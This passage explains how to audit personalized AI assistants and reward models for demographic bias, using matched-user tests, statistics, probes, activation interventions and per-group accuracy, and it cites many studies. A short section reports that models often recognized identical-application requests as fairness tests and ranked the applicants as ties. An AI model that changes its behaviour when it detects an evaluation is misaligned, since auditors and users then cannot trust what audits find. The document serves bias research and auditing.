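Suppose the auditor sends the hypothetical careers assistant 400 requests, each once with a male-coded history and once with a female-coded one. Switching to the female-coded history changes the answer from A to B for 45 requests and from B to A for 15, a flip rate of 15%. When the auditor reruns the 400 requests with nothing changed, 48 answers (12%) flip. With 400 requests, a rise from 12% to 15% could easily be chance.

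If the cue had no effect, however, a flip would be equally likely in either direction, and the auditor would expect about 30 each way. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, measures how far the flips depart from an even split:

(45 − 15)² / (45 + 15) = 900 / 60 = 15

Chance alone would produce a value this large about once in 10,000 times (p ≈ 0.0001). In the reruns, 25 answers moved from A to B and 23 from B to A, which gives 2² / 48 = 0.08, a value chance would often produce. The female-coded history therefore makes answer A less likely by 30 / 400 = 7.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 11 points.

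The test can miss effects that cancel out. If the cue made advice more cautious for would-be engineers and bolder for would-be nurses, 30 flips in each direction would give a statistic of zero. An auditor who suspects this should plan separate tests for the two kinds of job before running any tests.

The calculation also assumes that the 400 pairs are independent. If they all used one female-coded history, the auditor would learn mostly how the system responds to that history rather than to women in general, so the auditor should spread the requests across many names and histories.

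### Correcting for multiple comparisons and reading the changed cases

An audit of five traits with four cues each involves 20 tests. If none of the cues had any effect and the tests were independent, there would still be a 64% chance that at least one gave a p-value below 0.05. To correct for this, Holm's method multiplies the smallest p-value by 20, the next smallest by 19 and so on, stopping at the first result that is no longer below 0.05. The p-value in the worked example stays well below 0.05, since 20 × 0.0001 = 0.002. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings, which suits a first screening.

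Comparing the best-treated and worst-treated of several groups can also make noise look like bias. If eight groups differ only by noise, the expected gap between the highest and the lowest is about two and a half times the expected gap between two groups. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a benchmark for decisions by AI agents, warns against treating such a gap as bias without correcting for this effect.

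The auditor should then read all 60 changed pairs, ideally without knowing which answer went to which user. If, say, 20 of them concern jobs in another city, that would suggest that the assistant treats women as less willing to move. The auditor should also read some unchanged pairs, because two versions of answer A can still differ in tone.

### Names and other cues

OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) was the largest early study of this kind. The company took real requests to ChatGPT, generated answers for users with different names, and had GPT-4o judge whether the difference between two answers reflected a harmful stereotype. It didn't show GPT-4o the names. The study covered two genders, four racial or ethnic groups, 66 tasks and six models.

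Answer quality was the same across groups. GPT-4o flagged a harmful stereotype in about 0.1% of cases overall, and in up to about 1% in some areas with older models. Rates were highest for open-ended tasks with long answers, such as writing a story. GPT-4o's ratings matched those of human raters more than 90% of the time on gender. They matched less often on race, so the lower rate measured for racial stereotypes is less reliable.

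These figures are reassuring about crude stereotyping, but they might not reveal a problem like the careers assistant's. Both of its answers are sensible, and a judge who sees one pair at a time may not find a stereotype in either. Only a comparison across hundreds of requests shows that women get the cautious answer more often.

The study also used only names as cues. In January 2026 two teams reported that different cues can lead to different conclusions about the same group. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice to GPT-5.2 and two small open models. They signalled that a user was Black or White through a name, a past conversation or an explicit label, and also rewrote requests in African American English. They measured how much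 the cue changed the model's answer to each request, compared with its answer without a cue, then checked whether two cues for Black users changed the same answers in the same way.

| Cues compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Names from different lists | 0.99 |
| Past conversations from different datasets | 0.92 |
| Names and explicit labels | 0.84 |
| Past conversations and other kinds of cue | 0.70 |
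| Dialect and other kinds of cue | 0.49 |

When the team used the same kind of cue for Black and White users, the correlation between the two groups was 0.98. How they signalled race therefore mattered more than which race they signalled. Part of this similarity probably comes from the format, since any name adds an extra line before the request. But the differences between groups also changed with the cue. In legal advice from GPT-5.2, some cues led to more favourable answers for Black users and others to less favourable ones.

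*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six cues for gender, race and age across seven models and about 10.5 million answers. The average answers for each group were strongly correlated across cues, but the differences between groups depended on the cue. In one health example, Gemma 3 27B answered yes to the man and no to the woman when the prompt gave the user's name, no to both when it stated the user's gender, and yes to both when it contained only a past conversation.

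Explicit statements generally produced larger differences between groups than subtler cues. Weeber and colleagues consider real conversation histories the most realistic cue, because a model has one whenever a user sends a second message. No other cue consistently reproduced the effect of these histories. For a personalized reward model, histories should therefore be the main test, with names and explicit statements as additional checks.

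### When a cue changes more than identity

A serious objection to all of these tests is that no cue changes only the user's identity. A name also suggests class, age and region. *AgentFairBench* notes that Hispanic names may also act as a cue for immigration status, and therefore doesn't interpret those results as effects of race. Rewriting a request in another dialect changes many of its words. Mentioning maternity leave reveals both the user's sex and a career break that might reasonably affect the advice.

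Using several names for each group solves part of the problem. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, found that one model rated the pain of every other group slightly higher than that of White men. They had used two names for White men, and almost the whole gap came from one of them. Compared with Greg Baker, the other patients' ratings were 0.13 points higher on a ten-point scale. Compared with Todd Walsh, they were 0.01 points higher. If the researchers had used only Greg Baker, they might have reported a racial difference. (The gap is small, and they did not formally test the difference between the two names.)

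Another remedy is to vary the confounding trait independently. In a Chilean study of advice written in Spanish, Abeliuk and colleagues combined male and female names with names associated with high or low social status to estimate the effects of gender and status separately. Most differences were small. The clearest were the effects of status in career advice, where GPT-4o mini wrote more positively to users with high-status names, by about half a standard deviation, while Qwen 2.5 wrote more positively to those with low-status names.

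Even a careful auditor can't remove every association from a name, and Abeliuk and colleagues argue against trying too hard, since real users' names have those associations too. The associations matter less for a disparate impact claim, but for disparate treatment the auditor has to rule out class and the other associations as explanations for the result. Similar results from a name, a running club and an explicit statement of the user's sex would make a disparate treatment claim much stronger, because the three signals have little in common except sex.

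### Equal access and differences in tone

Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026), in *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, tested the kind of advice the careers assistant gives. They sent 30 career questions to GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B, asking every question as each of eight users who stated their age group, gender and whether they were born in the United States or were immigrants. Neither model refused to help, but GPT-4 hedged more with younger men than with older US-born women. Its hedging score was 0.73 for younger US-born men and 0.40 for older US-born women. Llama was less positive towards older immigrant women than towards younger immigrant men.

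This is a good reason to measure tone, but the evidence for these particular differences is weak. Amiri-Margavi and colleagues compared all 28 pairs of the eight identities on four measures in two models, which makes 224 tests. About 11 of those would give p-values below 0.05 by chance alone. The strongest hedging result has a p-value of 0.012, which would not be significant after correcting even for just the 28 pairs on that one measure. The difference is also small, at most about half a hedging word per answer. They collected only one answer for each combination, so the differences can't be compared with the variation between repeated answers to the same prompt. They call their results exploratory and did not correct the p-values.

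### Audits that found no surviving difference

The pain study by Young and Matthews is far more thorough. They tested 17 models, some in several configurations, on six cases of acute pain that they wrote themselves. They also tested most of the models on 50 cases written by a clinician. Each patient was a White, Black, Hispanic or Asian man or woman, and the prompt either stated this or gave only a name. They compared every patient with a White man on the same case, using the same random seed (the number that fixes a model's random choices) where the service allowed it.

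None of the 1,386 comparisons remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons across the study. Six remained significant under a weaker correction within a single model, and all six favoured Black patients. For example, one version of DeepSeek offered opioids to Black men about ten percentage points more often than to White men. On the clinician's cases, all but one of the 238 differences in pain ratings were shown to be smaller than a quarter of a point.

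Differences between models were much larger. The share of answers that gave the White male patient the high opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93%. For one model, moving from a local computer to a commercial service raised this share by about 25 percentage points, although the move also changed numerical precision and prompt format. A developer who changes the model or the way it runs should therefore repeat the audit.

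Vohra and Ravikiran got a similar result with 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage. They had chosen their main test in advance, and none of their 36 planned comparisons remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. Candidates at the top of a list gained 0.11 places, an effect about as large as any demographic difference.

### What a null result can show

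A test may find no difference between groups because the prompt already contains the answer. In a pilot for the pain study, the case description included the patient's own pain rating, and the models repeated it in 61% to 100% of their answers. Their ratings hardly differed between groups, but the pilot could not show how the models would assess pain without being given a rating. The researchers therefore removed the patient's rating before the main tests.

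A test can also be too small to detect a difference. With six cases, the researchers' case-by-case method could not produce a p-value below 0.031, so no result could have remained significant after correction. In their smaller study of four models, they could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in opioid recommendations. If 15% of pairs flip in the careers assistant, about 200 requests give an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 7.5 points, but the same chance of detecting a two-point shift would take about 2,900.

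Models may also detect that they are being tested. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave models four applications that were identical except for names associated with different races, the models ranked them as tied every time. They did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models described it as a fairness or bias test about 89% of the time. The ties could be a sensible response to identical applications or a reaction to the test, so the researchers based their ranking results on applications of varying quality, which the models rarely described as a test. An auditor of the careers assistant can avoid this problem by sending each request in a separate conversation.

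To claim that no important difference exists, an auditor needs an equivalence test. The company decides in advance on a limit within which a difference would be too small to matter, and the auditor checks whether the whole confidence interval lies inside it. If the limit is three points in either direction, a measured difference of one point with an interval from −2 to 4 is inconclusive, while an interval from −1 to 3 or narrower would support the claim. For hiring, Vohra and Ravikiran could rule out a ranking penalty as large as the one in an earlier study of charitable aid, but their data on lending and triage were not precise enough to do so.

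They also planted artificial disparities to test their method. The method measured a planted difference of 0.50 as 0.48, but it couldn't reliably distinguish differences of 0.10 or less from zero. Any developer can run the same kind of test by lowering w for a random half of the test users and checking whether the audit detects the difference.

These null results are good evidence that current general-purpose models don't openly favour one race or sex in short, structured tasks with clear cues. We can infer little from them about personalized reward models, because neither study used a system that stores what it has learned about a user. Even if a chatbot ignores the name "Emily", a reward model trained on users' past choices may still start Emily at w = 0.45.

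### Testing whether a signal has too much influence

A matched-user test can show that a signal changes the answer, but not whether that much influence is justified. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, measured this by asking four models which of two simulated patients should have priority. In the main version, each patient had twelve numerical fields. Eight determined the patient's true risk, and the other four were proxies whose values tended to differ between two groups that the prompt never mentioned. The researchers could set how much the proxies contributed to true risk, including not at all.

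They define a model's reliance on the proxies as:

reliance = P(model picks the patient, proxies as in group 1) − P(model picks the patient, proxies as in group 0)

Everything else about the two patients stays the same. For comparison, the researchers fitted a simple statistical model to the same 80 labelled examples that the language model saw, and calculated the statistical model's reliance on the proxies in the same way. If the language model relies on the proxies clearly more than the statistical model does, they call the difference an excess, and if it relies on them clearly less, a shortfall. Otherwise they report no resolved difference, which is consistent with warranted reliance but doesn't prove it.

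| What the proxies predict | Reference's reliance | DeepSeek-V4-Flash's reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 points | 24 points |
| A substantial part of the risk | 23 points | 21 points |

An ordinary matched-user test would give almost the same result in both rows, although DeepSeek's reliance is unjustified in one and about right in the other. The other models behaved similarly. On average, the four models' reliance rose by only about 0.05 points for each one-point rise in the reference's reliance. Checking accuracy wouldn't have exposed the problem either. In one condition, models whose accuracy differed by about two points differed in reliance by about 17 points.

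Part of the excess came from how the prompt displayed the information. Qwen's reliance was 27 points when the researchers labelled the proxies "level 1" to "level 4", compared with 10 when they used arbitrary two-letter codes. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 9 points with the level labels and roughly zero with the codes. A profile that describes a user as "ambition: level 2" might have too much influence for the same reason. Rewriting the label and rerunning the test is an easy way to check.

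Suppose an auditor of the careers assistant replaces "should I" with "I was wondering whether" in otherwise identical histories, and the share of users who see answer A drops by 20 percentage points. In past data, users who write "I was wondering whether" prefer A only five points less often than other users with the same earlier choices. The drop is therefore 15 points larger than the difference in preferences. The developer should reduce the phrase's influence even if nobody has settled whether it is a proxy for sex.

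The answer depends on which statistical model the auditor uses as the reference. Another reasonable model might give eight points instead of five, so the auditor should try more than one. Relying on a protected attribute can also be unlawful even when it is statistically warranted, as *Manhart* shows.

### Auditing long-running accounts

Assistants that remember their users pose a further problem, because a small initial difference can grow. Suppose the careers assistant starts a woman at w = 0.45 and a man at 0.55, and the starting value counts as much as four choices, as in the earlier example of a group prior. The company treats every answer a user accepts without complaint as a choice, recording 0.7 for answer A and 0.3 for answer B. The man keeps seeing A and the woman keeps seeing B, and both accept.

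| Answers accepted (hypothetical) | Her w | His w | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.31 |

The gap has tripled, although neither user has ever chosen between two answers. A test on new accounts would have found only the initial gap of 0.10. An auditor who looked only at the records after ten answers might conclude that the two users simply have different tastes.

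To catch this, the auditor can open pairs of matched accounts, run the same scripted conversations through both for several weeks, and send the test requests at fixed intervals. *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory* (2026) describes a simulation of this kind, in which an agent saves every exchange to its memory and the researchers periodically test it for bias. Ideally, the auditor sends the test requests to a copy of each account so that they don't become part of the original's history.

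The result depends heavily on the rules for updating memory. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) had models update a user profile, including demographic details, over eight rounds of conversation, and told them not to remove an entry unless a new message directly contradicted it. The paper acknowledges that this rule makes profiles grow almost automatically, so it examines differences between models instead of the growth itself. An auditor should use the real system's memory instructions, since a simplified copy could create or hide the problem.

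An advantage of synthetic users is that the auditor knows their true traits. *MemAudit* (2026) gives synthetic users hidden traits and checks which traits can be recovered from an assistant's memory after a series of conversations. The researchers chose traits that users could easily reveal, so they regard their recovery rates as upper bounds. They caution that the results may not apply to people who guard their privacy or whose circumstances change quickly.

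Real accounts are harder to get, but users in Europe can request their own data under the GDPR and donate it for research. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines data from 80 ChatGPT users who did this. Their accounts contained 2,050 saved memories, 96% of which ChatGPT had created without the user explicitly asking. About 28% contained personal data, and 7% contained data in the GDPR's specially protected categories, most often about health. These shares are approximate because GPT-4o did the labelling and agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time on average.

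The study measured what ChatGPT stores, not whether its answers differ between groups. Comparing the men's accounts with the women's wouldn't show whether sex affects the answers, because the two groups also differ in their jobs, interests and past requests. To test this with a realistic history, an auditor could copy a donated account with the owner's consent, change only the entries that reveal the owner's sex, and send both versions the same requests. The exported data may not include a learned vector or any reward scores, so an outside auditor would still need the company's help to measure the margins.

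## Testing whether the model represents and uses a protected trait

If the company gives an auditor access to the model itself, the auditor can run two more tests. The first uses a probe, a simple classifier that tries to predict a trait, such as sex, from the numbers the model holds about a user, to test whether the model represents that trait. The second is an intervention, which removes or changes the information about the trait and checks whether the scores change, to test whether the model uses it.

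A matched-user test can show no bias even when the model represents the trait. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) had open-weight models judge mortgage applications that differed only in names associated with different races. The decisions showed no bias, but the models' activations (the numbers each layer computes from the text) still carried information about race, and the differences between races grew from layer to layer. When the researchers shifted the activations along this difference, decisions changed in one direction but hardly at all in the other.

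Pushing a model's activations shows what it could do, but doesn't show how it treats ordinary applications. However, Tripathy and Buckmann found that adversarial prompts and light retraining could also exploit the hidden associations, which is another reason to repeat an audit after retraining.

### Reading a trait with a probe

The usual probe is logistic:

P(user is a woman) = σ(θ · h + b)

Here h is the user vector or a layer's activations, and training sets the weights θ and the constant b using data from users whose sex is known. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) describes such probes for a Llama 2 chat model, where h contains 5,120 numbers. The researchers added the unfinished sentence "I think the [attribute] of this user is" to each conversation and read the activations at its last word. Their probes were highly accurate, especially in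 later layers, but the conversations were artificial.

Probing is much harder on real conversations. Neplenbroek and colleagues trained probes on Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B, using conversations from PRISM and Community Alignment. The best F1 scores were about 0.7 for choosing between two equally common groups, where guessing gives 0.5, and about 0.4 for choosing among all the groups. Almost all the probes beat guessing in some of the later layers, but they were too inaccurate to classify individuals reliably.

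Artificial text can also give the probe the wrong direction. Eldagla and colleagues had two language models write examples of the same concepts from identical prompts, then compared the resulting directions. For "repetition", the cosine between them was −0.25, where 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite one. Directions from two halves of the same model's examples had a cosine of at least 0.85, so noise doesn't explain the difference. An auditor who asks one chatbot to write "women's" and "men's" conversations might similarly end up measuring that chatbot's writing habits.

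Asking the assistant what it has inferred about the user also can't replace a probe. In *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), when models didn't name a demographic group for the user, they most often replied that they had no access to personal data. A model can give that reply even if its activations encode the user's group.

### Why a successful probe does not show use

Suppose the hypothetical careers assistant stores a second number for each user (1 for women, 0 for men), but its scoring formula uses only w. A probe would identify every user's sex correctly, but deleting the second number would not change any score.

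Researchers can also reduce a real model's stereotyping by a trait without impairing its ability to recognize that trait. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (Shan and Mueller, 2025) studied Gemma 2 9B, which matched first names to genders correctly 87% of the time and also associated jobs with genders. The study used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many separate features, and set to zero the features that most influenced the name answers. This modestly reduced the gender bias in the job answers, by about 6%, and accuracy on names rose slightly.

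The best way to choose which features to remove differed by trait. For race and gender, removing the features with the most influence on the answer worked better than removing those most correlated with the trait. For stereotypes about education, removing the most influential features made the bias worse, and removing the most correlated ones worked better. A method that passes a test on one trait therefore needs to be tested again on any other trait.

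*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) compared models' internal estimates of users' expertise with the reading level of the answers those users received, and concluded that output tests underestimate the demographic associations inside models. This is a reason to run probes, but an association has not yet disadvantaged anyone if it never affects an answer.

### Why a failed linear probe does not show absence

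A logistic probe looks for a weighted sum that tends to be higher in one group than in the other. It can miss other patterns completely. Suppose the assistant has equal numbers of women and men, with these values of w:

| Hypothetical w | Share of women | Share of men | Answer shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0% | 20% | B |
| 0.45 | 80% | 0% | B |
| 0.55 | 0% | 80% | A |
| 0.70 | 20% | 0% | A |

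The average w is 0.50 for both women and men, so the best-fitting logistic probe gives every user a 50% chance of being a woman. Yet 80% of the women see answer B and 80% of the men see answer A. A decision tree, which can use several cut-offs, would identify everyone's sex from w.

An auditor should therefore also try a nonlinear probe, such as a decision tree or a small neural network. The auditor could also train a prompt, as *UP5* (2023) did with a recommender built on a language model. *UP5* left the model unchanged and adjusted an artificial prompt until the model's output revealed users' attributes. The predictions were better than chance, especially when they were based on people's film histories. Even if all of these methods fail, the model may still represent the trait, because the auditor may have had too few users to detect it.

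### Changing the user information and rescoring

The most direct intervention is to edit what the model reads about the user and score the same answers again. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) reports this test on three reward models, which scored answers to 127 questions under seven conditions that differed in the user's psychological profile. The profiles explained 7–30% of the variation in scores. One reward model favoured the user described as distressed and vulnerable over all other users, while another penalized that user most.

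These profiles are not protected traits, and the study scored only one answer per question. Only the differences between scores affect what a user sees, so an audit has to score at least two candidate answers and check whether the difference between their scores changes.

A learned vector contains no text to edit, so the auditor first has to find a direction in the vector space that corresponds to the trait. The fullest demonstration of this approach is in chat models.

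### The August 2026 study of film recommendations

*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) studies implicit personalization, in which identity cues change a model's answers even though the user has stated no identity. It tests five chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters: Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen3 8B, Qwen3 14B and Phi-4. None of these is a reward model or keeps a learned vector for each user.

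GPT-4o wrote 50 sets of matched conversations. In the cued versions, each of the user's five messages contained a cue to race, gender or age, such as a Kwanzaa celebration, the slang "no cap" or a question about playground games. The neutral versions had the same structure and topics without the cues. The nine cued conditions were Black, Asian and White; male and female; and child, adolescent, adult and older adult. Every conversation ended with a request for five films.

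The team measured how much the plot summaries of the recommended films differed in meaning from those of the films recommended in the neutral conversation. It also measured the share of the five films that GPT-4o associated with the cued group, minus the same share for the neutral conversation. A human who relabelled 90 films agreed with GPT-4o on 93% of the race labels, 83% of the gender labels and only 63% of the age labels, so the age results are less reliable.

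The internal signal is the size of the change that the cues cause in the model's activations:

s = ‖h(cued) − h(neutral)‖ / ‖h(request alone)‖

Here h is the activation at the last word of the request, and the bars denote vector length. To choose the layers, Yan and colleagues ran the neutral conversation but swapped in one layer's activation from the cued conversation. They kept the ten layers where this swap brought the model's next-word predictions closest to those for the cued one, and averaged s over them.

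Recommendations shifted significantly in 31 of the 45 combinations of model and condition. They shifted in seven of the nine conditions for Llama, Qwen3 14B and Phi-4, in six for Mistral and in four for Qwen3 8B. The team counted a shift as significant if either measure passed an uncorrected test, and chance alone would produce about four or five significant results. Black cues and child cues shifted recommendations in all five models, and White cues shifted them in none.

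| Cue | Correlation of s with the change in plot summaries | Correlation of s with the change in tagged films |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.49 to 0.82 | 0.72 to 0.85 |
| Child | 0.39 to 0.71 | 0.48 to 0.80 |
| White | at most 0.34 | 0.18 in one model, too few changes to measure in the others |

The highest correlation in the study was 0.87, for Asian cues in Llama. Correlations were close to zero in several conditions with weak shifts, such as adult cues in Qwen3 14B. On Llama, the team also tested requests for books and articles. The correlation for female cues was 0.66 with tagged films, but 0.17 with tagged books and −0.10 with tagged articles, so a signal that works for one kind of request may not work for another.

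Adding White cues would change little if the models' default recommendations already resembled those for White users, as Kantharuban and colleagues found with other chatbots. The White result therefore doesn't mean the models treated White users neutrally.

A larger problem is that the topic of a cue can itself affect the recommendations. A model may recommend children's films after a question about playground games because it has inferred that the user is a child, or just because the conversation was about playgrounds. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't distinguish these explanations. The correlations link the cues to the recommendations, but they don't show that the models inferred anyone's race or age.

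### When several cues appear together

The team then combined two kinds of cue, such as race and gender, in the same conversation. In the three models they analysed, the change in plot summaries was 28–38% smaller than the sum of the changes each kind caused alone. Some of this shortfall may come from the measure, because any change in wording can alter the recommendations a little, and adding two separate changes counts that variation twice.

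Inside the models, the race and gender signals combined more simply. A weighted sum of their separate activation changes reproduced much of the combined change. In Llama, the average weights were 0.84 for race and 0.80 for gender. Across models, 30–42% of the combined change's length remained unexplained.

The effect of one trait sometimes depended on another. In Llama, replacing White cues with Black ones raised the share of films tagged by race by 26 percentage points when the user also seemed female, but by only 10 when the user seemed male. Only 12 of 405 such comparisons remained significant after correction. Still, an auditor who tests race and sex separately can't assume that the effect for Black women is the sum of the two.

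### What happened when the team removed the signal

To test whether the signal affects the answers, Yan and colleagues averaged the activation changes for one kind of cue into a single direction v and reduced it while the model was answering:

h′ = h − α(v · h)v

With α = 1, this removes the component of h along v. The strongest setting, α = 5, reverses that component and makes it four times as large. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the share of films associated with the trait.

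| Model and trait | Other cue present | Exact removal | Strength with the largest reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, race | Age | −5.9 | −13.0 |
| Qwen3 8B, race | Gender | −1.9 | −9.2 |
| Mistral, gender | Race | −0.9 | −16.9 |
| Llama, race | Gender | −1.7 | −3.0 |

The results from exact removal are better evidence of how the models normally use the signal. They are convincing for Qwen3 8B. In a separate run, removing the race direction again lowered the share of race-associated films, by 6.0 and 1.8 points, while an equally large change in a random direction raised it by 0.9 and 0.5 points. For Mistral, nearly all of the large reduction appears only when the change goes far beyond removing the direction.

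The removal often affected the other trait too. Content associated with the target trait fell significantly in seven of 18 combinations of model, cue pair and trait, and the other trait's content stayed the same in only three of those seven. When the team reduced the race direction in Qwen3 8B, race-associated films fell by 13.0 points and age-associated films fell by 10.4.

Telling the model to ignore demographics was usually less effective than the intervention. Measured by plot summaries, the intervention moved Qwen3 8B's recommendations up to 9.2 times as far from the cued ones as the instruction did, and in Mistral the instruction sometimes moved them the wrong way. In Llama, however, the instruction cut the share of tagged films by 5 to 8 points for gender and age, while the intervention didn't cut it.

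Exact removal had small side effects. Accuracy on 500 general-knowledge and reasoning questions changed by at most 0.6 points, and 76–89% of recommendations stayed the same. At α = 5, accuracy fell by up to 2.8 points and only 39–59% of recommendations stayed the same. Some of the lost personalization may have been useful, since a child is better off with films suitable for children. The team did not check whether a probe could still detect the trait after removal.

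### The matching test for a personalized reward model

A limited search found no published study that probes a personalized reward model's user vectors for protected traits and then removes what it finds, so this section describes a procedure rather than reporting results. The closest published check is a plot by Ryan and colleagues, who turned their written personas into vectors, reduced them to two dimensions and looked for demographic clusters. They saw no clear clusters, but this is only weak evidence that the vectors don't encode demographic traits, because a classifier can find differences that a two-dimensional plot can hide.

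The auditor should first confirm that the user vectors affect predictions, using the check described earlier. If they do, the auditor should then train the reward model on a dataset whose participants reported their own traits. PRISM records gender, age, ethnicity and religion, among others, and Community Alignment records gender, age, ethnicity and political stance. If the model uses shared reward directions with personal weights, the auditor should probe each user's combined reward direction, because the individual weights have no fixed meaning.

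The probe must be tested on people it was not trained on. The study by Eldagla and colleagues included 1,029 PRISM users, so testing on a fifth of them would use about 206 people and give a margin of error of about seven percentage points. Rotating the test group until everyone has been in it once reduces the margin to about three points.

The auditor should compare the probe's accuracy with two baselines. First, the auditor shuffles the sex labels among the users, retrains the probe and repeats this several hundred times. The real probe should be more accurate than nearly all of the shuffled ones. Second, the auditor trains a classifier on only the topics of each person's conversations. If this classifier identifies sex correctly 62% of the time, and including the user vector raises that to 63%, the vector adds almost no information about sex beyond the topics.

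The topic of a conversation can affect a model's advice more than the user's demographic group does. Neplenbroek and colleagues placed salary questions after PRISM conversations and compared the salaries that Gemma recommended to pairs of users. When both users had discussed the same topic, the salaries differed by an average of $1,483 within a demographic group and $1,508 between groups. When they had discussed different topics, the averages were $1,677 and $1,681. A difference in topic therefore added at least $173 to the average gap, while a difference in group added at most $25. But topics can also act as proxies for demographic traits. Younger people had more conversations about job searches, which led to lower recommended salaries.

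Another control helps show where the information came from. Eldagla and colleagues randomly reversed people's recorded choices and refitted their model, and its predictions fell to chance. If an auditor probes the user vectors from such a model and can still identify users' sex, the information must come from the prompts and answers, because the randomized choices no longer reflect users' preferences.

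The last step is erasure. The auditor finds the sex direction v using one set of users and removes it from the vectors of another set:

u′ = u − [v · (u − ū)]v

Here ū is the average user vector, so everyone ends up with the average value along v. Yan and colleagues suggest LEACE, a more thorough method that leaves nothing a linear classifier can use while changing the vectors as little as possible. The auditor should then train new probes, including nonlinear ones, on the edited vectors. Neither method would help with the w values in the table above, because the two groups' averages are already equal.

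Finally, the auditor scores the same stored drafts with the original and edited vectors and counts how often the chosen draft changes. The careers assistant's single number w is too simple for this test because removing its only direction would give every user the same value. Suppose the company has moved to vectors of 20 numbers, and the auditor has 500 stored requests from women and 500 from men.

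| Hypothetical edit | Choices flipped | Women who see A | Men who see A | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 200 (40%) | 300 (60%) | 20 points |
| Random direction, equally large change | 58 | 198 (40%) | 298 (60%) | 20 points |
| Sex direction | 120 | 250 (50%) | 270 (54%) | 4 points |

The random edit flips 58 choices without affecting the gap, so the number of flips alone is weak evidence that the model uses sex. The sex direction accounts for 16 points of the 20-point gap. The reward model clearly uses something that distinguishes women from men, but that could be a real preference for security that is more common among women.

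To tell the difference, the auditor can check how well the edited vectors predict choices the model has not seen. If accuracy falls, the direction contained information about what people want. If accuracy stays the same while the gap nearly disappears, the direction was shifting predictions for women towards answer B without making them more accurate.

Even a clean result covers only the reward model. The auditor also has to test the activations and answers of any assistant the company has already trained with that reward model.

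## Comparing how accurately the model serves different groups

Even if the company removes everything related to sex, race or age from the careers assistant, and an auditor confirms that no trace of these traits affects the scores, the assistant may still predict some users' preferences much worse than others'. Users whose preferences it predicts poorly keep seeing the answer they like less, even though the system applies the same rules to everyone.

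### Measuring accuracy by group

To measure this, the auditor holds back some of each user's choices, as in the earlier test of the user terms, and calculates for each group g:

accuracy(g) = correctly predicted choices by users in g / all held-back choices by users in g

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of these figures, and the gap is the highest minus the lowest.

Suppose the assistant predicts choices with 80% accuracy for its 900 users under 60 and 55% accuracy for its 100 older users. If every user makes the same number of choices, overall accuracy is 77.5%, even though the assistant does little better than a coin flip for older users. If an update raises accuracy to 83% for the younger group and lowers it to 50% for the older group, overall accuracy rises to 79.7%, and a developer who tracked only that figure would call the update an improvement.

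The gap can also mislead if the auditor reports it alone. A model that is 50% accurate for both age groups has no gap, but it serves both worse than the assistant did before the update. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) warns that a report can record a gain in fairness that came from making the model worse for everyone. The auditor should therefore publish each group's accuracy before and after any change.

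An accuracy gap resembles disparate impact more than disparate treatment. The company trains one model to make as few mistakes as possible overall, without treating older users differently because of their age, but this neutral practice works badly for them because they supply only a tenth of the data. The legal argument would follow the stockroom example. The company would defend its training method as necessary, and the claimant would look for an equivalent of the step stool, such as a training method that serves older users better without much burden on the company. However, none of the cases described earlier was decided on prediction accuracy, so the claimant would also have to show that poor predictions led to poor service.

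The model may be less accurate for one group because people in that group choose almost at random between two answers, and no model can predict such choices well. One way to check is to train a separate model for that group and see how much more accurate it is.

### Users with rare preferences

The most direct evidence on personalized models concerns people with unusual tastes. *PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tested three of the methods described earlier (P-RLHF, VPL and GPO) and an ordinary reward model that ignores the user, comparing accuracy for a majority and a minority of users in two datasets.

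All of the users are simulated. In the first dataset, Personal-LLM, each prompt has eight answers, and ten existing reward models have scored each answer. A "user" is a set of random weights on those ten scores. The team created 100 users and called the 15 whose preferences the others shared least the minority. With the team's chosen setting, nearly all of a user's weight falls on one reward model, so these users are close to copies of the ten models. The second dataset, DSP, has answers in five styles and 500 users, each of whom always prefers one style. Of these users, 60% prefer the academic style, 25% prefer the business style, and 5% prefer each of the three minority styles.

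| Accuracy | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 56.67% | 87.88% | 31.47% | 78.76% |
| VPL | 50.33% | 86.71% | 30.91% | 77.18% |
| GPO | 34.00% | 88.82% | 33.73% | 78.22% |
| P-RLHF | 70.33% | 89.29% | 69.67% | 78.40% |
| P-RLHF with extra weight on minority data | 73.33% | 90.12% | 72.73% | 76.38% |
| PAFO | 75.00% | 91.06% | 74.47% | 78.72% |

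An accuracy of 34% is worse than guessing, which suggests that GPO applied the majority's tastes to people with the opposite tastes. On Personal-LLM, both VPL and GPO were less accurate for the minority than the model that didn't personalize.

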